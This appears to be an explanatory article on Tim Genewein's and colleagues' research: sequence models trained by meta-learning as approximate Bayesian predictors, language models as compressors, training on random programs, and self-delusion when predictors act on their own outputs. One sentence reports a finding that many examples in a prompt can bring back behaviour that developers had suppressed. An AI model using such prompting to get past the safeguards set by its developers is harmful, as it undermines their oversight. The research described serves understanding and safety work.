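# Tim Genewein on agents as Bayesian predictors and delusions in sequence models

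## Tim Genewein's career and the idea behind his work

Tim Genewein is a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies neural networks trained to predict sequences, such as large language models. With Pedro Ortega, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and others, he has argued that a network that predicts well across many tasks learns to do approximate Bayesian inference. It behaves as if it held many hypotheses and reweighted them as data came in. Researchers from this group also found that such a predictor can draw false conclusions from its own actions once it starts to act. Nearly all of this work is joint, and Ortega led the two papers that most of it builds on.

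### Career

Genewein studied telematics in Graz and joined a sensorimotor learning group in Tübingen as a doctoral candidate in January 2012, according to his page at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. There he worked with Daniel Braun on bounded rationality, the study of how to choose well with limited information processing. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013), Genewein and Braun argued that this limit leads to abstraction, because an agent that cannot process enough information to respond separately to every situation has to treat some situations alike.

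In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) describe a shop that recommends a second purchase. The ideal match for an item, such as a sleeve for a laptop, earns 3 units of utility, and the category's best-seller earns 2.2. When the optimal recommender can process only a little information, it mostly recommends category best-sellers. When it can process effectively none, it gives every customer the same recommendation.

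Other experiments looked for Bayesian reasoning in human movement. In *A sensorimotor paradigm for Bayesian model selection* (2012), Genewein and Braun had people in virtual reality judge which of two processes had displaced a cursor. Bayesian model selection explained the participants' choices better than simple heuristics did. In *Occam's Razor in sensorimotor learning* (2014), they had people draw curves through noisy points. The participants favoured the simpler of two models, and neither physical effort nor a preference for smooth curves could explain this.

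By 2018 Genewein was at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, working on compressing neural networks. *Variational Network Quantization* (Achterhold, Köhler et al., 2018) used Bayesian inference to decide which weights a network could drop and which it could store in a few bits. By May 2019 he was at DeepMind, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), the paper on delusions, lists him under "Deepmind Safety Analysis". He is first author of the June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*.

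### The argument of 2019

When asked what number follows 1, 2, 3, 4, almost everyone answers 5. But the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, and its next value is 29. Both answers fit the data, so the preference for 5 has to come from the learner. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this puzzle to ask where a learner could get such preferences if no programmer writes them in, and they answer that it can learn them by practicing on many tasks.

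The technique is memory-based meta-learning: training a network with memory on many tasks, so that it adapts to a new task through its memory while its weights stay fixed. A round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a task θ from a prior P(θ), which fixes how often each task turns up.
2. Draw a sequence x from that task, with probability P(x | θ).
3. Clear the network's memory and feed it the sequence one symbol at a time. Before each symbol the network gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and pays the log-loss: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened.
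4. Adjust the weights to lower the total loss, and start again.

The network never sees θ. It sees only the symbols, and everything in the argument turns on that.

Write π(x) for the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, which is the product of its step-by-step forecasts. Its average loss is then

average loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · [−log π(x)]

Because π(x) does not depend on θ, one can do the sum over tasks first. That sum gives the overall frequency of each sequence in training, P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), which is a mixture of all the tasks weighted by the prior. Adding and subtracting log P(x) then splits the loss in two:

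average loss = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)]

The first term is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no network can remove. Training can shrink only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the mixture to the network. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π(x) equals P(x) for every sequence that can occur, so the best possible network is the one whose forecasts match the mixture's.

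A mixture sounds like a fixed average, which would make a poor learner. But the forecast of the next symbol, given the past, works out as

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) · P(next | θ, past)

and the weights P(θ | past) are the probabilities of the tasks after Bayes' rule has taken the past into account. This is a Bayesian mixture predictor, one that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, weighting each by its probability given the data so far. A network that matches it has to adapt within a single sequence even though its weights no longer change.

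### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaged over all coins, the chance that a sequence starts heads, heads, heads, tails is 1/20, and the chance that it starts that way and then continues with heads is 1/30. So among 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 begin this way, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The best forecast after this start therefore gives heads a probability of 2/3.

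Counting gave that number without anyone applying Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues describe training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule", meaning that the sequences that share a past are already a sample from the right posterior. A network that fits the statistics of those sequences therefore learns to make the Bayesian prediction. For this prior, the general rule is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which here is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2).

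With base-2 logarithms, log-loss is also the number of bits an ideal code based on the forecasts would use to encode the outcomes. Arithmetic coding gets within a small constant of that number for a whole sequence. For the coin, the code lengths are as follows.

| Flip | Forecast of heads | Outcome | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 0.585 |
| 3 | 3/4 | heads | 0.415 |
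| 4 | 4/5 | tails | 2.322 |
| 5 | 2/3 | heads | 0.585 |

The mixture's total is 4.91 bits, compared with 5 for a forecaster that assumes a fair coin throughout. After four flips the mixture was behind, at 4.32 bits to 4, because it had given the lone tail a low probability. The mixture does better on average over coins and in the long run, but a fair-coin forecaster can beat it on a particular short sequence.

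The loss at the fifth flip also splits into entropy and divergence. Across all sequences with this start, the forecast of 2/3 has an average loss of 0.918 bits, which is the entropy. A network that used the raw frequency of heads, 3/4, would average 0.943 bits. The extra 0.025 bits is the KL divergence, the only part that further training could remove.

Uncertainty about the task also adds only a limited amount to the mixture's total loss. If the true task had prior probability w, that loss exceeds the loss of a forecaster who knew the task from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. With 1,024 equally likely coins, the difference is at most 10 bits. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this line of work, gives this bound as one of the mixture's basic optimality properties.

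Ortega and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network (20 memory cells) on sequences of ten coin flips. An ideal predictor needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same memory state. When the researchers plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, its states formed a grid much like the ideal one, though they compared the two by eye and on only one toy problem. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) later tested this systematically in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

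### What the argument assumes

The derivation is short, and as mathematics there is little in it to dispute. Its assumptions carry the weight.

The network needs enough capacity to represent the mixture's forecasts. Coin flips require little capacity because the forecasts depend on the number of heads, not their order. After ten flips there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible counts of heads. When a task has no such symmetry, the number of histories the network must distinguish grows exponentially with length.

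Training also has to find the best network, or something near it. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", and the proof does not establish that gradient descent will find such a network. Sequences that rarely occur in training contribute little to the average loss, so a network can score well overall while its predictions on unusual inputs are far from the mixture's. The same may be true of sequences longer than any in training.

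The test tasks also have to come from the same prior as the training tasks. A perfect predictor trained only on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6 would never give heads a probability above 0.6, even after a thousand heads in a row. Its prediction would be Bayesian but badly wrong, because its mixture included no coins with a higher bias.

Even when all three conditions hold, the proof determines only what the network outputs. It doesn't show that the network computes those outputs by tracking something like Bayesian weights. That is a separate claim about the network's internal workings, which is why the memory plots mattered to the authors.

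One might also object that nobody trains a language model by drawing labelled tasks from a prior. Ortega and colleagues have a partial reply, which they call spontaneous meta-learning. Suppose a predictor with finitely many memory states reads one endless stream from a source that also has finitely many states. Some memory state must keep recurring. If the stream is cut at each recurrence, the pieces look like separate sequences that start from the same memory state, each with its own hidden "task", which is the state of the source at the cut. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream then amounts to meta-learning, though no one designed the tasks. But no one controls what the network learns to adapt to either, which Ortega and colleagues flag as an open problem for AI safety.

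### Seeing and doing

The 2019 paper also covers systems that act as well as observe. Its equations for these systems update on observations in the usual way but treat the system's own past actions differently.

Suppose someone keeps a daily log of a barometer's needle and of whether it rained, but never records the air pressure. Pressure is then a latent variable: a fact that shapes the data but is not shown to the model, as θ was for the network. Pressure moves the needle and also brings the rain. If a person now takes hold of the needle, its position becomes an action, and pressure is a confounder, meaning a latent variable that influences both an action and its outcome. (In the log, pressure chose the position. Now the hand does.)

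Conditioning means updating beliefs on an observation, written P(rain | needle low). An intervention, written P(rain | do(needle low)), sets a variable from outside, so its value is no evidence about its usual causes. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the difference between learning that an event is true and making it true.

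Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, that it rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, and that the needle matches the pressure 90% of the time. Reading a low needle raises the probability of low pressure from 50% to 90%, so the probability of rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Pushing the needle down by hand leaves the probability of low pressure at 50%, so the probability of rain stays at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The two sums differ only in the weights on the two pressures. A model that pushes the needle and then uses the first sum commits the error that Ortega and colleagues named self-delusion in 2021.

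Genewein and colleagues turn this into a procedure on a tree that branches at each step of a process in causal order, which here is pressure, then needle, then rain. Conditioning on a low needle means deleting every path on which the needle is high and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining paths, which also changes the probabilities at the earlier pressure branch. Intervening means changing only the branches that set the needle's position and leaving everything before them unchanged.

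The procedure needs the causal order, which the log does not contain. The same table of needle positions and rainy days would also fit a world in which the needle controlled the pressure. In that world, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of rain to 74%.

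## What networks trained on prediction learn to compute

Only experiments can show how closely real networks match the Bayesian mixture. The clearest tests use problems small enough for researchers to calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

### Small tasks with a known best answer

Mikulik and colleagues used 14 such problems. In ten of them, a network observes draws from a hidden source, such as a biased coin or a three-sided die, and predicts the next draw. The other four are two-armed bandits, games with two levers that pay out at unknown rates, where the player must balance trying both against sticking with the one that looks better. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTMs, recurrent networks that can hold information in memory over many steps, from different random starting weights. They trained the prediction networks to minimize log-loss and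 the bandit networks by reinforcement learning.

After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal. For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues measured this by summing the KL divergence between the network's forecasts and the ideal ones over an episode. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. The ten training runs differed at first, then converged on the ideal behaviour. The 2019 paper had only assumed that training would find the best network, and on these tasks training did find it.

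To compare the inner workings as well, the researchers trained a small network to translate an LSTM's memory state into the ideal predictor's state after the same observations, which for a coin is two counts. They measured state dissimilarity, the distance between the translated state and the ideal predictor's actual state, and output dissimilarity, the difference between the LSTM's forecast and the ideal predictor's forecast from the translated state. They also ran the comparison in reverse, writing translated ideal states into the LSTM's memory.

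Translating the LSTM's states into the ideal predictor's states gave low values for both errors in almost all cases. In the other direction, the LSTM's outputs were sometimes clearly off. The authors suspect that the LSTM's memory holds more information than prediction requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same ideal state but can leave the LSTM in two different states, and a translation from the ideal state can produce only one of them. The LSTM can keep such states separate because merging them would not in itself lower the log-loss.

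A more serious problem is that state dissimilarity was often no lower after training than before. An LSTM with random weights already sends almost every history to its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts from it even though the network has learned nothing. Low state dissimilarity is therefore weak evidence that training built a Bayesian memory. The reverse comparison is a better test because it changes the memory and observes the output, but the match there was poorer. Overall, the results strongly support Bayesian behaviour but only partly support Bayesian internals.

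The tasks were also very easy to represent, because two to four numbers, updated by simple rules, summarize everything that matters in the past. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTMs with networks that received only a few recent steps as input, performance fell sharply. They warn that the 2019 paper's assumptions about capacity and training may not hold on more complex tasks.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) went further in *Learning Universal Predictors*, using bit sequences in which the chance of the next bit depends on earlier bits, and the number of earlier bits that matter varies. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for such sources. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer (the architecture behind language models, which uses the whole past sequence instead of carrying a memory state) matched the algorithm, and the largest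 LSTM came close.

### Prediction as compression

Nobody can calculate the ideal mixture for internet text, so tests on large language models must be indirect. One option is to measure compression, since log-loss is also a code length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually came next, then splits that part in the same way. For the coin that came up heads, heads, heads, tails, with heads always on the left, the steps are:

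| Flip | Forecast of heads | Outcome | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 0 to 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | heads | 0 to 1/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | tails | 1/5 to 1/4 |

The width of the last interval, 1/20, is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Every binary fraction that starts with 0.00111 falls inside it, so the five bits 00111 identify the sequence. The receiver runs the same predictor, draws the same intervals and reads off the flips. A more probable sequence ends in a wider interval, which takes fewer bits to identify. An arithmetic coder can use whatever probabilities a model supplies. The audio format FLAC is less flexible because its coding step assumes one fixed type of distribution, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains.

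The largest model in the 2023 tests was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from text. The researchers gave it a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes, and left its weights unchanged. Chinchilla shrank the images to 48.0% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG. It shrank the speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla, but its results table and the 2026 review both have the higher figures.)

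Delétang and colleagues attribute this to adaptation within each piece, though they could not rule out that the training text contained some images or audio in encoded form. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters trained only on Wikipedia showed no such flexibility, and its "compressed" images were more than twice the size of the originals. The result fits the Bayesian account but doesn't rule out others, because any method that adapts quickly and predicts well will also compress well.

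The receiver also needs a copy of the model to decompress the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so including it raises the compression rate on one gigabyte of images from 48.0% to 14,048%. PNG's program is a few kilobytes and hardly changes its rate. Chinchilla saves about a tenth of a gigabyte per gigabyte of images compared with PNG, so it would make up for its own size only after roughly 1.3 terabytes of images. The raw rate measures how well a model predicts with what it has already learned, while the adjusted rate also includes the model's size.

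Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to compete with their own size included. They trained transformers of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 GB of text, images or audio, or on mixtures of these. They then tested them on a gigabyte from sources outside the training set, such as Reddit posts for models that had learned from Wikipedia, books and patents. The best results, with model size counted, were:

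| Data | Small transformer | LZMA2 (general-purpose) | Best specialized format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 48.7% | 69.9% | 53.8% (FLAC) |
| Images | 28.5% | 54.5% | 26.0% (JPEG-XL) |
| Text | 21.7% | 28.6% | none tested |

The small models won on audio and text but lost to JPEG-XL on images, although the paper's abstract lists JPEG-XL among the formats they outperform. They are too slow to be practical. Compressing the gigabyte of audio took them about 85 hours, while FLAC took less than three minutes.

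The small transformers transferred poorly to new kinds of data, and none beat the standard compressors on a kind missing from its training. Extra training data of another kind did not help either, since a model trained on 33 GB of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text plus as much audio or images. Training on prediction is therefore not enough to produce the broad adaptation that Chinchilla showed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* places the start of this ability somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billion-parameter scale. But the large models also had bigger and more varied training sets, so size may not be the only cause.

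### Training on random programs

The hypotheses in a trained network's mixture depend on its training data. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case: Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses, with simpler ones given more weight. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p). The probability that a sequence starts with x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

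A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. If some computable process generates the data, the total squared error of the forecasts stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for that process, however long the sequence runs. Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all.

Grau-Moya and colleagues drew training data from M, Solomonoff's mixture, by running random programs on a universal computer. When the program's bits are random, any particular program of ℓ bits occurs with probability 2^−ℓ, which is its weight in M, so the outputs are samples from M. By the 2019 argument, a large enough network that learned to predict these samples perfectly would perform Solomonoff induction.

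In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues had to cap each program at 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers chose a sampling scheme that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They proved that such a scheme keeps the mixture universal under mild conditions, mainly that every finite program has some chance of being sampled. The sampling can therefore favour programs that resemble human tasks.

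Larger networks predicted the outputs better. All of them beat a benchmark the researchers calculated from the generating programs, though the researchers call it loose. Transformers trained on program outputs also became slightly more accurate on algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string. The ideal predictor is uncomputable, so no one can measure how far these networks fall short of it, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that the networks share its universality.

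### Longer sequences

The networks in that study were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the transformers failed even on the bit sources where they had matched the exact mixture, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests the transformers may have failed because they used fixed positional encodings, which mark each symbol's position, and were never trained on positions above 256.

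Position tags are only part of the problem. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on inputs longer than those in training. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory they require. Regular tasks, such as arithmetic modulo a fixed number, need only a fixed set of states. Reversing a string requires a stack, and binary addition requires a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere. Transformers and plain recurrent networks failed to generalize beyond regular tasks. LSTMs also managed some tasks that need just counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape got further. More data did not fix this, even for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

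A mixture that contained the hypothesis "reverse the string" would settle on it after a few examples, then reverse strings of any length. A network can match that mixture on every input of training length without having learned the rule, which limits the Bayesian reading.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues reported in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) that transformers generalize better, though still imperfectly, to sequences longer than those in training when their position tags are drawn at random, in increasing order, from a range much longer than the training sequences. Within the range of their training, transformers can learn elaborate computations. Ruoss and colleagues trained one on positions from ten million chess games, with evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish, and it played strongly without explicit search, though not as well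 as Stockfish.

### Whether language models are Bayesian

The 2026 review combines these results by describing large sequence models as amortized Bayesian predictors. Training does the heavy computation of weighing hypotheses in advance, so a single pass through the network can approximate the answer. The review argues that more varied training data brings the mixture closer to Solomonoff's, but acknowledges that the gap is still large and will never close completely.

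They also accept that nobody knows how to define a "task" in internet text. That makes the claim hard to test, because if no one can write down the prior, a defender can explain almost any behaviour by proposing a suitable one.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck et al., 2024) avoids this problem with a test that does not depend on the prior. In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt. When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin flips, Bayesian forecasts have the martingale property, which means that each forecast equals the average of the forecasts the predictor expects to make one step later. For example, after three heads and a tail, the coin predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise that to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and the expected value, 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, is again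 2/3. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in leading language models.

According to the review, its theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the violations measure how far a model is from that optimum. This reconciles the theory with the violations but leaves it with no firm prediction about any actual language model. A different defence seems stronger. A model could fail the check and still be a good Bayesian predictor of text, though not of coin flips, because order matters in most written text and people who type out "random" flips tend to produce patterns.

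*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) studies simplified networks trained on regression, where a prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs and the network predicts the output for a new input. The paper splits the expected error into the error that even the ideal Bayesian predictor would make and a "Bayes gap", which is the trained network's additional error. It proves that this gap shrinks as the number and length of training prompts grow, provided the network grows too. Uncertainty about the type of task fades exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

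Their transformer gives every example equal attention, which suits data whose order carries no information but not ordinary text. The proof also considers only the network with the lowest training loss and does not address whether training finds it. Wakayama and Suzuki also cite supporting experiments from 2025. Reuter and colleagues found full Bayesian inference in context, and Arora and colleagues found that Bayesian scaling laws predict when many examples in a prompt will bring back behaviour that developers had suppressed.

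### When a small gap becomes a large error

Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network very close to the ideal mixture inherits the mixture's guarantees on average, with a small loss, but that these guarantees can fail badly for individual sources.

Let η be the KL divergence from the mixture to the network over a whole sequence, in bits. The network's total squared error, averaged over sources according to the prior, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most (ln 2)η, or about 0.7η. For a single source with prior weight w, the excess can be on the order of η/w. If η is 0.001 and w is one in a million, the average excess is below 0.0007, but the excess on that one source can be on the order of 1,000. The ideal predictor's total error on that source is at most about 14.

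The proof constructs such a network. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of that sequence a probability of one in a million. Suppose we then change the network so that it predicts the 1,000 bits after this opening as if they were fair coin flips. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average loss, because the opening is so rare under the mixture. But this source always produces the opening, so each of these forecasts adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 500.

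The theorem gives a worst case and does not show that gradient descent produces networks like this, but a low average loss cannot rule them out. The review divides a model's loss on a given source into the source's entropy, the ideal predictor's shortfall and the gap between the ideal predictor and the network. Li and Teng's results imply that this sum holds on average over the prior but not for each source separately. An η of 0.001 is not a cautious choice for a real model, because the divergence accumulates over the sequence. A gap of 0.01 bits per symbol comes to 10 bits after 1,000 symbols.

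If developers raise a rare family of tasks to 1% of the training data and η stays at 0.001, the η/w term for the family's average error falls to 0.1. Li and Teng take this as an argument for adding real or synthetic examples of tasks that are rare but important. They leave open how to extend their guarantees to sequences longer than those in training, where the transformers of Grau-Moya and colleagues failed.

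## How a predictor misleads itself when it acts

An obvious way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it on recordings of an expert, have it predict the expert's next action, and carry out the predicted action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) showed that this can fail even when the predictions are perfect. Ortega and Daniel Braun had already pointed out the problem in 2010.

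### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement, θ, always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many such rounds, but its data include only which box the expert opened (the action a) and what was inside (the observation o).

The model predicts well when it only watches the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

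When the model itself plays, its forecast is 50:50, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this pick as it did on the expert's, it again forecasts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2, yet it will find the frog half the time.

The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention. The two methods give these probabilities for θ, where ∝ means that one still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

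Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two updates differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The expert's action is evidence about θ because the expert knew θ, but an action the model picks without knowing θ is not. Without the factor, each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2 until the box is open, and the probability of finding the prize also stays at 1/2.

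The probability-tree algorithm of Genewein and colleagues gets the second answer by changing only the branches that decide the action. In the box problem, the intervention has to use the branch to the wrong box, which the expert never takes, and the algorithm gives that branch a probability of 1.

Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error because it treats actions as inputs chosen from outside the model. The error appears when a single model represents both the actions and the world.

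### A bandit with five arms

The box problem ends after one move. Ortega and colleagues used a five-armed bandit to show what happens when the model keeps acting on its false conclusions. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

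Suppose the model's first pull is arm 3, and it pays nothing.

| | Arm 3 is best | A given other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability after conditioning | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Probability after intervening | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Conditioning makes arm 3 look better after a failed pull. The pull itself counts 6 to 1 in favour of arm 3 over any given rival, and the failure only 3 to 1 against it, so every losing pull doubles the odds. After five losing pulls of arm 3 in a row, the probability that arm 3 is the best is 0.89 under conditioning and 0.001 under intervening.

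The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, one pulled arm 2 in 14, and one found arm 1. Under intervening, all three runs tried several arms first and then mostly pulled arm 1. Over their last five rounds, they pulled it 14 times out of 15.

The three runs are only an illustration, and they don't quite fit the stated model. An imitator of this expert should never pull any arm with a probability above 0.6, but in the first run it pulls arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which would happen at most about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers may have used a more decisive rule than the one they printed. Either way, the direction of the error follows from the formulas.

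Acting by intervention is Thompson sampling, an established method for bandit problems. The agent draws one hypothesis about θ at random, according to its current probabilities, and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true.

The delusion disappears if there is no confounder or if the model sees θ before it acts. It is negligible if the observations reveal θ quickly, though how informative they must be depends on the expert. Let ε be the chance that the feedback is misleading, meaning that the best arm fails to pay or another arm pays (0.25 in the example). Each time arm 3 is pulled and doesn't pay, its odds against a given rival are multiplied by 6ε/(1 − ε). This factor exceeds 1 when ε is above 1/7, so failures then strengthen the false conclusion, while they weaken it when ε is below 1/7.

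In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues reran the bandit for 2,000 steps under many error rates and found sharp boundaries of this kind. On one side of a boundary, a learner that conditioned on its own actions eventually matched the expert. On the other side, it could pick an arm at random, with a one-in-five chance of being right, and repeat it indefinitely. A less reliable expert made conditioning safer, as the formula implies, because each of its actions is weaker evidence about θ. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition "latching" and connect it to earlier reports of imitation-trained driving systems that kept repeating their last steering or braking action.

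### Language models as agents

A language model's actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes, and its observations are the tokens people supply. Both go into the same context, and training on human text doesn't teach the model to weigh them differently.

Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a user supplies the first and third words and the model writes the second. θ stands for information that human writers have and the model lacks, such as facts, intentions or moods. To predict the fourth word correctly, the model should update its probabilities for θ on the first and third words and leave out the factor for the second, P(x₂ | θ, x₁). A model trained on human text keeps that factor, because in its training data the person who wrote the second word knew θ.

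*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to name the author of a research paper, lacks the information, and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author are usually right, so once the guess is in the context, the model treats it as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in the next sentences. This would explain why a model sticks to a wrong guess, which is one part of what people call hallucination, but not why it made the guess in the first place.

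Ortega and colleagues also warn about model-written text that ends up in later training data. If a new model learns from that text as it does from human writing, it treats the earlier model's guesses as evidence about the world.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is a change to training. It is a form of memory-based meta-learning with an expert standing by:

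1. Draw a task θ and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model forecast the expert's next action, then draw an action from that forecast and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point. The model pays the log-loss on the expert's answer, and the answer is then thrown away, so it never enters the model's memory.
4. Have the model forecast what it will observe. The world responds to the action the model really took, and the model pays the log-loss on that response.

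The last step is factual teaching because its loss depends on what happened, whereas step 3 is counterfactual teaching because its loss depends on what the expert would have done.

This works for the same reason the coin predictor became Bayesian, which is that the network learns the frequencies in its training data. In the box problem, the model now opens box 1 in about half of all training rounds, wherever the prize is. The prize is in box 1 in half of those rounds, so a network that fits the data learns to forecast 1/2. The actions in its history come from a player who did not know θ, so the network learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

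The expert has to be available during training because the model's own actions lead to situations that the expert's actions never would. After three failed pulls of a bad arm, only someone who knows θ can supply the right answer for step 3.

Recordings cannot replace the expert. If a recording starts with the expert pulling arm 1 and the model pulls arm 3 instead, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 does not help, because it probably comes from a task in which arm 3 was the best.

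More recordings of the expert don't fix the problem. When the expert's first pull is arm 3, arm 3 is the best arm 60% of the time, so it gives a reward in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of cases. When the model pulls arm 3 without knowing anything, it gives a reward in 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% of cases. Even infinitely many recordings would only make the 55% estimate more precise. To get from 55% to 35%, the model needs assumptions about the hidden θ, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build those into meta-learning.

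The training method was less new than the explanation. According to Swamy and colleagues, counterfactual teaching with log-loss is equivalent to FORWARD, an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. It also resembles DAgger, a better-known method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. DAgger was originally designed to help learners that stray into unfamiliar situations, a problem that shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when θ is hidden, the bias remains however good the predictions are.

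### Practice without an expert

Having an expert answer questions throughout training is expensive, and later work shows that it is sometimes unnecessary. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run if it practises in the real environment and adjusts until its behaviour resembles recordings of the expert. This guarantee requires that the history eventually reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes be reversible. A learner that only studies recordings has no such guarantee, and in some problems it never recovers from its early mistakes.

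They also ran tests on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, while the learner saw only whether it was too slow or too fast. Adding the learner's last five steps to its input lowered performance when it was trained only on recordings, even though those steps should have helped it work out the target. Performance did not drop sharply for a learner trained with DAgger. These tests used an expert who could answer questions, so only the proof supports the version without one.

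Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own outputs removes the delusion. They tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change. They first trained a small transformer on recordings of experts playing. Because the experts knew the whole code, the transformer learned that the lock opens once someone has flipped the last switches. The researchers then had the transformer play, labelled its failures, and trained it on those games.

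Their measure of delusion is the KL divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true chances. With practice, it fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games the model solved hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice corrected its forecasts without supplying the five missing digits.

The warning about models that learn from model-written text still applies, even though the padlock games seem to contradict it. Each game ended with a label that showed whether the guess had worked. A web page that repeats a model's guess about Maxwell usually has no such label, so training on it can only reinforce the guess.

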